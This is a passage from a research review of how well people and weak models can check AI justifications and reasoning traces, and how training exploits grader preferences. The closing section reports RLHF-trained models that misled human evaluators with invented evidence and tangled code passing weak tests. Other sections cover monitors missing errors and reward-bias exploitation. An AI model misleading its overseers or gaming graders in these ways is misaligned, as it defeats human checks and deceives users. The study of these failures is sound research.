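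This pattern could come from more persuasive writing or from errors that are harder to judge. A model that gets 98% of school maths questions right probably fails on the odd or ambiguous ones, which a small judge may be unable to assess however clearly the model explains itself. There are also very few such errors to count. Greater accuracy doesn't always come with lower verifiability. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick was the most verifiable model, with a verifiability score of 0.833 and an accuracy of 90.3%. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

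### Rewriting the justification

In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, editing the presentation of justifications did not reliably make errors easier to find. They had Tulu rewrite the justifications in three ways: as numbered steps, in precise professional prose, and in a shorter version without repetition. On GSM8K, all three rewrites lowered verifiability for all three models tested, by 0.015 to 0.080, and the shortened version did worst. On competition maths and factual questions, the effects were mostly small and inconsistent.

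The rewrites changed more than style. The instruction for numbered steps also required the rewriter to spell out steps the original had skipped. The rewriter was a small model, so it may have lost or blurred details that would have exposed a mistake.

Two methods worked, each on one kind of question. For maths, the rewriter compared the justification with other answers the model had given to the same problem, then rewrote it to point out doubtful steps. This raised verifiability in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.024 to 0.083. The extra doubt sometimes reduced accuracy on right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on competition problems, correct verdicts rose by about 11 points on wrong answers, whether or not the judges had already doubted them, but fell by 5 points on right answers that the judges had already doubted.

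On factual questions, comparing answers gave no consistent gain, perhaps because a model can make the same factual error every time. For these questions, Zhu and colleagues split each justification into separate claims and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check them. The rewriter then inserted a visible note beside each claim that was wrong or uncheckable. Verifiability rose by 0.026 to 0.086.

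The second method is close to telling the reader the verdict. A judge that sees a note saying a claim is false can just follow it, so the gain depends on how good the fact-checker is. This may still be useful, but it is different from making an argument easier to follow. No human readers saw any of the rewrites.

### Length, hedging and misplaced confidence

A justification can also change how sure people feel without helping them judge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people each estimate the probability that a model's answer was right for 40 questions from exams and trivia quizzes. In the main comparison, they varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. For one set of exam questions, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version was a sentence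 of about nine words that gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

Making explanations about a hundred words longer made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, where guessing gives 0.5.

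Most of these readers knew too little about the subjects to check what they read. On the exam questions, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's answer had been right in 39% of those cases.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, members of the public mostly voted against the longer version of an answer. The two results are compatible, since a reader can find an answer tedious and still believe it more because it is long, even when it is wrong.

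Hedging looks more promising. People gave lower ratings to answers that began with "I am not sure", and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues got the second result by selecting, from ratings they had already collected, the cases where the wording happened to match the confidence. They didn't test matched wording on a new group.

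Zhu and colleagues had little success with the same idea. They rewrote the least confident justifications to sound uncertain and varied how many they rewrote. The best policy was usually to hedge all of them or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. This is probably because hedging conveys the model's confidence, so it helps only if that confidence is informative. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78, far better than people did from ordinary explanations. In the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, confidence was often a poor guide to whether an answer was wrong.

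People who check factual claims with a model's help can be overconfident too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants given explanations or retrieved text reported an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their verdicts were wrong. Participants without such help were much less confident.

### When an explanation lets a person check

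Fok and Weld (2023) theorize in *In Search of Verifiability* that these failures occur because an explanation improves a person's decision only as far as it helps that person verify the AI's recommendation. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer may not help them do that.

The central example is a maze. An AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. If the AI only says "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. This check can show that the maze has a solution but not that it has none, because another path might work even if the drawn one runs through a wall.

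A small change to the question removes the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI names the one closest to the entrance. Drawing the path to that exit shows that it can be reached, but not whether either of the other two is closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three.

The theory's support comes from 29 results in earlier experiments that compared a person and an AI working together with each working alone. In five of the results, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and all five teams did better than either the person or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. Three of those teams also did better than either alone, but so did teams in which people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

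The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the outcomes were already published. They could easily have judged an explanation checkable because people had done well with it. They also concede that the theory may seem self-evident. It is still useful because much research had aimed at explanations that are faithful to the model's reasoning or pleasant to read, and the theory implies that neither quality is enough.

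The theory fits the exam and trivia results well, because reading a hundred words about an unfamiliar subject doesn't enable anyone to check them. Under the theory, explanations are worst at exposing wrong answers that come with credible reasons. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, but the review goes on to call the film terrible.

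### Why a new display helped and a rewrite didn't

Zhou and colleagues found that changing the display helped readers catch errors, but Zhu and colleagues found that changing the style of a justification mostly didn't. Both used GSM8K, so the subject matter can't explain the different results. Their methods differ in several ways, and the experiment by Lim and colleagues falls between the two.

| Experiment | What changed | Errors | Readers |
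|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Interactive display | Planted | People |
| Lim and colleagues | Organisation of fixed text | Planted | People |
| Zhu and colleagues' rewrites | Style of fixed text | The models' own | Model judges |

The choice of readers probably matters most. With colour-coding and a slower pace, people don't have to hold a dozen figures in their heads. A model judge has the whole text at once and doesn't lose its place, so neither can help it much. That the rewrites failed with model judges is therefore poor evidence that they would fail with people.

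Interactivity seems less essential, since Lim and colleagues found large differences in how well people located errors in fixed text. However, GPT-5 wrote each format separately, and the content varied along with the layout. They found almost no difference in how often people noticed that something was wrong. Noticing an error is closer than locating one to the yes-or-no verdict that Zhu and colleagues collected, so the two studies may disagree less than they appear to.

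Planted errors could also make a new display seem more helpful than it is. If somebody alters one step of a correct solution, that step may be inconsistent with the steps around it, and a graph that lines up the figures can reveal the inconsistency. But a model that misreads the question may carry the mistake through consistently from the first line, and a graph of that solution would show no inconsistency.

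Fok and Weld note that content and presentation both affect how easily a person can verify an answer, which is consistent with both results. A better display can make an answer easier to check when the reader already has the information needed, as in school maths, but it can't supply a missing fact. Showing people the models' own errors in an interactive graph would test this directly, but nobody seems to have done it.

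### Errors in the versions that model judges prefer

Human reviewers may be worse at finding errors in other work than they are in school maths. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that shifted a rating by four points, but only 29% of those that shifted it by two. They also rarely acted on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct.

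None of these studies measures both how well people find errors in a presentation and whether model judges prefer it. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues recorded which formats a model judge would choose. Zhu and colleagues used model judges to decide whether answers were right, not to choose the better of two versions. Sun and colleagues collected human and model votes on the same data-analysis reports but didn't test whether people could find the mistakes in them.

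No study appears to have measured how well people find errors in the versions that model judges prefer, which is the main gap in the evidence. So far, the claim that model judges prefer text that people check poorly depends on combining model preferences measured on one set of answers with human error-finding measured on another.

The experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could take a set of answers, half of them known to be right and half known to be wrong, and write two versions of each with the same claims and errors. A model judge would choose between the versions, and people would check one of the two, picked at random, without knowing which the judge had chosen. The study would need about 300 human verdicts on wrong answers for the chosen versions, and as many for the rejected ones, to detect a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of errors caught. It would need more if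 each person judged many answers. It would also need a similar number of verdicts on right answers, to show whether people had become better at finding errors or just more suspicious.

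## Studies of reasoning traces that help models and burden people

Reasoning traces allow a more direct comparison, because different readers use the same text for different purposes. Developers train smaller models on the traces of larger ones, a practice called distillation. They also pass traces to a monitor, a model that checks the reasoning for errors. People read traces to find out why a model gave its answer. Researchers measure how much a trace helps a model by testing what the model can do after reading it or training on it.

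### Training on traces that people find hard to follow

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) started with traces that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 produced while answering questions about what else was true during some event or period. Each question came with a set of facts that contained the answer. The researchers kept only the traces that led R1 to the right answer. GPT-4o-mini turned each trace into a summary of under 100 words and, separately, into an after-the-fact explanation. A program produced a fourth kind of trace by picking out the relevant facts, which guaranteed that the reasoning was correct.

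Bhambri and colleagues then fine-tuned four small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 3,798 of these questions. Each version of a model was trained on one kind of trace, always paired with the right answer. On 950 new questions, R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in every model except Qwen3-8B. In all four models, the program's traces gave lower accuracy than the summaries and explanations.

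People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. Each of 100 participants (the paper also gives the number as 125) saw five examples of one kind of trace, rated their agreement with statements about it on a five-point scale, and reported how demanding and frustrating the task was.

| Rating | R1's trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
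| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 3.46, so they are probably averages. R1's traces came last in every row. The program's traces didn't score best on every measure, since their readers reported more effort (2.86) than readers of the summaries (2.39) or explanations (2.17).

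These ratings show that R1's traces feel hard to read. They don't show that people check the traces badly, because nobody had to find a mistake. Lim and colleagues' results show that people's sense of how hard a trace is to read doesn't always match how well they check it.

The four kinds of trace also differ in much more than readability. A model trained on R1's traces learns to write at length before it answers, which gives it more room to work out the problem. A model trained on the program's traces learns to copy a fact or two. The benefit may come from the extra working and have nothing to do with what people found confusing. Testing this would require training a model on traces as long and thorough as R1's but well organised, which Bhambri and colleagues didn't include.

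Other training experiments suggest that missing steps do matter. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on websites by imitating a stronger model. The trained model completed 41.5% of the test tasks when its training data included the full reasoning and 33.6% when it included none. Cutting each block of reasoning off at 250 characters lowered the figure to 26.8%, perhaps because the model learned to stop reasoning partway through.

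The same study produced a weaker student, at 24.4%, when the teacher had a larger thinking budget. The teacher's visible traces didn't get longer. The researchers suspect that it did more of the work internally and wrote out only a condensed version, though they didn't test this. More detail isn't always better, however. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that a detailed derivation may be in a form that a particular student struggles to learn, and builds its traces by repairing the student's own attempts.

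### What a weak model can do with part of a trace

Legibility is how easily a reader less capable than the writer can follow and check a text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures it by giving a weak model the beginning of a strong model's trace and letting the weak model finish the task. The weak model should be able to take over early if the trace spells out its steps, instead of getting stuck on skipped ones.

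The study collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Two weak models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, then received the traces that had led to the right answer. They saw each trace in growing portions, with three more sentences each time, and after each portion they could write up to 1,024 more tokens (words or word fragments) before answering.

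Let *a(x)* be the share of problems the weak model gets right after reading the first *x* percent of the trace. The partial-trace score, which Roytburg and colleagues call first-order transfer utility, is the average over 50 evenly spaced portions:

$$U = \frac{1}{50}\left(a(2) + a(4) + \dots + a(100)\right)$$

A trace that reveals everything in its last sentence scores low, because the weak model fails on all the earlier portions. The table shows the ranks of eight of the 12 models.

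| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for partial-trace score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the strongest and most efficient models rank lowest. That describes OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models well, but Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 are nearly as accurate and rank first and third. Across all models and subjects, the correlation between accuracy and partial-trace score is −0.39, which is only a tendency. The reported confidence interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, is very narrow because the resampling kept the same 12 models, so it doesn't show how much the correlation would change with different models.

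Some of the accuracy figures are also doubtful. QwQ-32B got 40% of the maths problems and 50% of the science questions right, although every other model scored higher on maths. No model could write more than 8,192 tokens, and a response that reached the limit before giving an answer presumably counted as wrong. This would lower the accuracy of models that write long traces, which tend to have the highest partial-trace scores.

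The score correlates much more strongly with trace length (0.68) than with accuracy. Half of a long trace contains more working than half of a short one. When Roytburg and colleagues removed the effect of length, the new ranking still correlated with the old one overall (0.73), but less strongly on maths (0.41) and science (0.44).

A trace can also help by stating the answer early. When Roytburg and colleagues counted only the portions in which the answer hadn't yet appeared, Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on maths and from second to ninth on science. OpenReasoning-32B came first on all three subjects, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three. So stating the answer early partly explains Kimi-K2's top place, but not most of the ranking.

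Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, examined what the receiving model takes from a partial trace. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest, when receivers had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When receivers could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. Roytburg and colleagues' weak models could also continue reasoning, so they were probably using the working as well as copying the answer. On a broad multiple-choice exam, though, Cheng and colleagues found that receivers often succeeded because they already knew the subject.

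### Weak monitors and reward models

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether traces with high partial-trace scores are easier to check. They gave complete traces to weak monitors, which had to classify the reasoning as fully correct or not. Some of the wrong traces came from problems that most of the models had failed. For others, Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted an error into a correct trace.

On maths, the monitors did better with the traces of high-scoring models. Phi-3-Mini flagged 81% of DeepSeek-R1's own wrong traces and 73% of Kimi-K2's, but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Across 11 models, the partial-trace score correlated with the share of Phi-3-Mini's flags that were justified, at 0.87 for the models' own errors and 0.90 for inserted ones. Phi-3-Mini could solve only 21% of the maths problems itself, so a monitor can sometimes check work it couldn't have produced.

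The result is weaker elsewhere. On the logic questions with inserted errors, high-scoring traces led to fewer false alarms, but Phi-3-Mini caught no more of the errors. On science, no positive link remained once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, and all the monitors performed close to chance. A monitor can redo a line of algebra, but clear writing can't make up for knowledge that a monitor or a human reader lacks.

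The results also depended on which model was the monitor. OLMo-3-7B caught no more of the maths errors that high-scoring models made themselves than of those the other models made. On inserted maths errors, Llama-3.2-1B did worse than chance overall and caught fewer errors in the high-scoring traces than in the others.

Reward models' scores were almost unrelated to how much a trace helps a weak reader. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, the correlations between the partial-trace score and the scores of three reward models ranged from −0.09 to −0.05. One of the three, a recent Skywork model, gave higher scores to models whose traces release useful information at an even rate, but those models also write the shortest traces, so its scores may reflect brevity. Either way, developers who relied on these reward models would have little reason to expect traces that a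 weaker model can follow.

### Strong and weak readers

GPT-OSS-120B's traces may skip steps that a capable reader can fill in but Phi-3-Mini can't. Most people would struggle with such gaps too. The important difference may therefore be between strong and weak readers, whether machines or people. If so, developers could use a cheap, weak model instead of a person to test whether a trace is readable.

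Roytburg and colleagues' data mostly contradict this hypothesis's prediction that strong and weak models will get the most help from different traces. They repeated the test with stronger recipients. On 151 maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 53 percentage points higher than the original weak models when working alone, yet its ranking of the 12 writers correlated at 0.92 with Phi-3-Mini's. Across all the stronger recipients and subjects, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

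A milder version of the hypothesis, that strong readers benefit from the same traces but depend on them less, may still be true. Phi-3-Mini's score on those maths problems varied by 26 points depending on whose traces it read, compared with 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 16 for Qwen3-4B when it continued the trace as its own reasoning. However, Qwen3-4B scored as high as 98%, which left little room for variation at the top.

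Familiarity seems to matter as well as strength. When the reader was Qwen2.5-14B, writers built on Qwen models rose by an average of two places on maths. A reader's size is also a poor guide to how much it will benefit. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) gave complete traces from four models to seven others and counted how many of each reader's own mistakes a trace corrected. On school maths, the figure was 81% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 49% for a Falcon model with 10 billion and 62% for a Gemma model with 12 billion. A 70-billion-parameter Llama had 99% of its maths mistakes corrected but only 45% of its science mistakes.

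Part of this may come from how Aggarwal and colleagues ran the test. On its own, the largest Llama answered only 304 of 833 school maths questions correctly, far fewer than such a model normally gets right when it writes out its working. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma got 50 of 757 four-option science questions right, when guessing would give about 189. Some of the mistakes that traces corrected probably happened because the models didn't write out their working or answered in the wrong format.

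In that study, the ranking of writers by how much they helped varied widely between receivers, whereas in Roytburg and colleagues' study it was more consistent. The two results conflict little, because Aggarwal and colleagues used complete traces for questions that all four writers had answered correctly, and on school maths the writers differed by only six points. The differences between writers are larger when the receiver has to finish the work.

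The hypothesis also predicts that people and weak models will benefit from the same traces. The student models in Bhambri and colleagues' study were all small, and most of them learned best from the traces that people found hardest to read. But this is only indirect evidence against the hypothesis, because training on thousands of traces is a different task from following one.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, report a link between model and human readers that doesn't depend on the models being weak. They gave one reasoning model's traces to other models and measured how much this increased agreement among the models' answers. Traces that produced more agreement also tended to rank higher with people. This counts against a general opposition between machine and human readers, but it doesn't show that people prefer the most accurate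 traces, because models can agree on a wrong answer.

### What a weak model can't stand in for

The results for DeepSeek-R1 show the difficulty with using a weak model in place of a human reader. R1's traces ranked third of 12 for helping a weak model finish a problem, but people rated them the most demanding of the four kinds they saw. The first result compares R1's traces with other models' traces, and the second compares them with shorter accounts of R1's own reasoning. Even so, length probably explains much of the difference. A person reading 5,000 tokens of false starts may give up or skim past the step that matters, while a weak model can process them all and benefits from any useful step.

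A weak model also lacks the knowledge that a specialist would bring to a trace, so Phi-3-Mini's near-chance performance on science is weak evidence of how a chemist would do. Roytburg and colleagues tested no people and acknowledge that legibility for models and legibility for humans could differ. The agreement between students and model judges in *Justified or Just Convincing?* is too weak to establish whether they do.

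People may also want a trace to explain how the model reached its answer. Finishing the problem or checking the result can't test whether it does. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can tell which sentences in a trace affect later ones. They removed one sentence at a time from traces for school maths problems and recorded whether the model then changed a later sentence. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions, picking from four earlier sentences the one whose removal changed the later one.

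Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. No participant reached 50%, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's.

The test is harder than it sounds. In one example, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would probably pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but the problem also states the length, so the model can continue without that sentence. The right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model goes on to something else. People who fail this test can still check the arithmetic well. They are more likely to go wrong if they use the trace to explain the model's behavior.

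### Whether odd-looking traces carry meaning

The sprint example suggests that text that looks like filler can affect what a model does next. Researchers disagree about how much a trace's ordinary meaning affects a model. Bhambri and colleagues found that training on deliberately incorrect traces, paired with right answers, worked about as poorly as training on the program's correct traces. This suggests that a trace's correctness may matter little in training, at least for short traces on this kind of question.

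Meaning clearly matters when a model reads a trace to answer a question. Aggarwal and colleagues had each writer insert an error into its own trace while keeping the length and tone. On school maths, the altered traces made receivers abandon 49% of the answers they had previously got right. About a quarter of the altered traces that the annotators agreed on were incoherent, so confusion may account for some of the damage. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, weak models scored 33 points lower on average when they continued from wrong traces instead of right ones. These findings are compatible with the training results, because only a model in training is given the right answer alongside the bad reasoning.

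These experiments used mostly ordinary language. Some traces look much stranger, but there is little evidence that the model has invented a compressed language of its own, as people sometimes suspect. Late in long traces, DeepSeek V3.2 drops verbs and shortens "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. It also occasionally writes the wrong Chinese character, as a person would by choosing the wrong one on a phonetic keyboard. Both habits look like imitations of hurried human notes.

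The traces of OpenAI's older model o3 are harder to explain. They contain runs of words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" in places where those words make no ordinary sense. Repeating a word doesn't save space, so the runs may be a by-product of training, but they could still affect the answer. Other terms seem to have acquired stable meanings of their own, which a person or a weak monitor would have to learn before checking the reasoning.

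## Training experiments in which a grader's preferences become the target

A grader that slightly favours bullet points does little harm when it compares two answers once. Its preference matters more when developers use its scores to choose which answers a model gives, or to train the model, because bullet points then get the same small advantage in every choice.

### How selection enlarges a small preference

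The simplest use of a grader's scores is best-of-n selection. The writer produces n answers to one question, and the grader picks the one it scores highest.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for a bulleted list. The writer uses a list in one answer out of five, whether or not the answer is right. The writer gets easy questions right half the time and hard ones once in 50 tries. The table shows what the selected answers look like.

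| Answers to choose from | Easy: right | Easy: has a list | Hard: right | Hard: has a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| 4 | 94% | 38% | 8% | 56% |
| 16 | over 99% | 81% | 28% | 77% |

The share of lists rises from 20% to about 80% on both easy and hard questions. On an easy question, 16 attempts nearly always include several right answers, and the presence of a list determines which one is selected. On a hard question, all 16 are usually wrong, and the presence of a list determines which wrong answer is selected. The 16 answers to a hard question have a 97% chance of including at least one with a list, but only a 28% chance of including a correct one.

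A bonus of 0.01 would produce the same table, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. Real graders don't give every right answer the same score, so a bonus that small would decide fewer selections.

Training goes further because it changes the writer. Developers commonly train a model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, with a coefficient *η* that sets the strength of the penalty. If a list adds *b* to the score and has no connection with the rest of it, the best possible writer under this objective uses lists with probability *p′*, where *p* is the original probability:

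$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{b/\eta}$$

With the same bonus of 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the share of lists would rise from 20% to 40%. With a coefficient of 0.01, it would exceed 99.9%. These are the shares at the optimum, and training often stops before reaching it. But training can reinforce only what the writer produces, and a writer that solves a problem once in 50 tries produces far more lists than solutions.

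### Bold text and lists

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traced a preference for formatting from the training data to a reward model and then to a model that writes. The models, built on Llama 3 8B, are now old, but the experiment shows each stage separately.

In one experiment, researchers removed every answer containing the format being tested, either bold text or a list, from a set of preference data. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had that format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. A reward model trained only on the cleaned data picked the version with a list in 51.0% of test pairs. Adding list pairs that made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, raised this to 77.5%. The same proportion of bold pairs raised the model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%.

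These additions had an unusually strong effect because the two answers in each pair differed only in format, so every pair reinforced the same preference, and the cleaned data had no counterexamples. In ordinary data, formatted answers are sometimes rejected, and they also differ from the alternatives in other ways, so a 1% imbalance would probably have much less effect.

Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model biased towards both formats for best-of-n selection. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are much smaller than in the worked case. One likely reason is that the writer used lists in nearly all its answers to some questions and in almost none to others, so for those questions the grader had little choice between answers with and without lists.

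Training had a larger effect, partly because it began with a model that used little formatting. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a writer on pairs of its own answers, ranked by a reward model. It can use a single batch of answers, or the writer can produce new ones after each round of training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also keeps scoring new answers as the writer changes.

| Writer | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval score | School maths |
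|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one batch | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The two methods that kept generating new answers increased bold text far more than training on a single batch did, even though Zhang and colleagues used the same number of requests to the reward model for both versions of DPO. Once the model being trained starts using more bold text, the reward model has more answers with bold text to reward in the next round.

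AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. After three rounds of DPO, the model's AlpacaEval score more than tripled, while its score on school maths rose by less than four points and its score on a coding test hardly changed. AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for formatting, and GPT-4 strongly favoured formatted answers in the same paper. Some of the gain may therefore come from formatting, but the model may also have learned to give more helpful answers.

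Heavy use of bold text also appeared without a deliberately biased reward model. Zhang and colleagues report that a model another group trained from the same starting point, using an ordinary reward model, put bold text in 41.5% of its answers. That was more than any of the models trained with the deliberately biased reward model.

People didn't compare the writers' answers from before and after training. Since Bharadwaj and colleagues' voters mostly liked more structure, some of them might have preferred the later answers. The experiment shows that training exploits a grader's preference, but not whether the result is worse for readers.

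One correction gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and used only the first for grading. This lowered its preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little change in its score on a general test of reward models. Deleting the formatted examples reduced the bias almost as much, but it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at grading. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a writer on the corrected model, so they don't know whether it would learn to exploit something else.

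### Length and other targets in 2026

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows why that last test matters. It used a fixed critic, a model that estimates how good each answer is, whose raw scores favoured short answers. The researchers trained one writer on the raw scores and three others on scores corrected for length to different degrees. Training on the raw scores made answers 35.2% shorter. Answers became 4.2% shorter with one partial correction, 12.8% longer with the other, and 33.6% longer with the full correction.

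Neither longer nor shorter answers were more likely to be correct, so the writer's drift in length came from whatever link between length and score remained. A correction that was complete on paper therefore produced about as much drift as no correction, but in the opposite direction. Developers would have to train a writer, at least briefly, to find a setting that doesn't change answer length.

Correcting one bias can also shift the problem to another feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens because reward models rely on several superficial cues that tend to occur together. If developers remove the reward for length, a writer can still gain from the other cues. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases. The retrained model picked the version with a list 84% of the time, up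 from 68.5% for the original.

Reward models still respond to length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between length and the scores of reward models whose developers trained them to avoid length bias. The correlations alone don't prove bias, but a further correction didn't lower them, and one rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

Training on a machine reader's preferences can also improve a model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that learned from a model judge's comparisons of its answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared each answer with its neighbours in a ring. Every answer appeared once in first position and once in second, which cancelled any preference for one position. The judge didn't see the model's reasoning.

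This training raised scores by 13.2 points on a coding benchmark, 8.8 on a broad test of knowledge and 2.7 on mathematics. These gains are selected, and the training also caused some regressions. The developers used the writer from step 20 to limit drift, although a different checkpoint scored higher with the judge. They also subtracted points for repetition and mixing scripts, so the judge's preferences weren't the only target.

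They had more trouble controlling the length of the reasoning. When they rewarded the shortest trace, the model stopped reasoning. Another scheme cut reasoning by 60% but lowered the model's score on AIME, the mathematics contest, by more than 25 points. They settled on a penalty that doesn't favour any particular length.

The benchmark gains can be consistent with *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025), which found that model judges' preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. A judge may be unreliable for ranking many different models but still provide a useful signal in one carefully monitored training run.

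### Answers that won approval without becoming more accurate

None of these experiments tested whether people became worse at finding errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did test this, using two tasks. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on human preferences.)

In the first task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. A reader with access to the story then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and a student had ten minutes to accept or reject it. The student could run the program and write tests for it. The study used 35 experienced readers and 10 students experienced in Python.

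Wen and colleagues trained the models on rewards meant to imitate human approval. For the stories, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

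| Source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of story arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the difference. With the first reward, readers misjudged 42.9% of all answers, right and wrong, before training and 58.5% after, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, so they weren't checking less carefully.

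The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. In one case, a model made up statistics about academic publishing, and the reader cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained models' wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and often passed every test the student wrote.

These results don't isolate a machine reader's preference. Both reward models for the stories had learned from people, so they may have inherited people's weaknesses. The reward for programs didn't involve reading the code, so a program couldn't get a higher reward by being tangled. The loss of readability must have been a side effect of something else in the training.

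A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), casts serious doubt on the story results. It examined the study's code and found that the training software had cut each story to about a tenth of its length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The software also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may explain the dense code.

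The critics repeated the training that used the Chatbot Arena reward, but with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they gave both the writer and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the other changes but without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the difference. They didn't repeat the tests with people, the experiment with the other story reward, or the training on programs.

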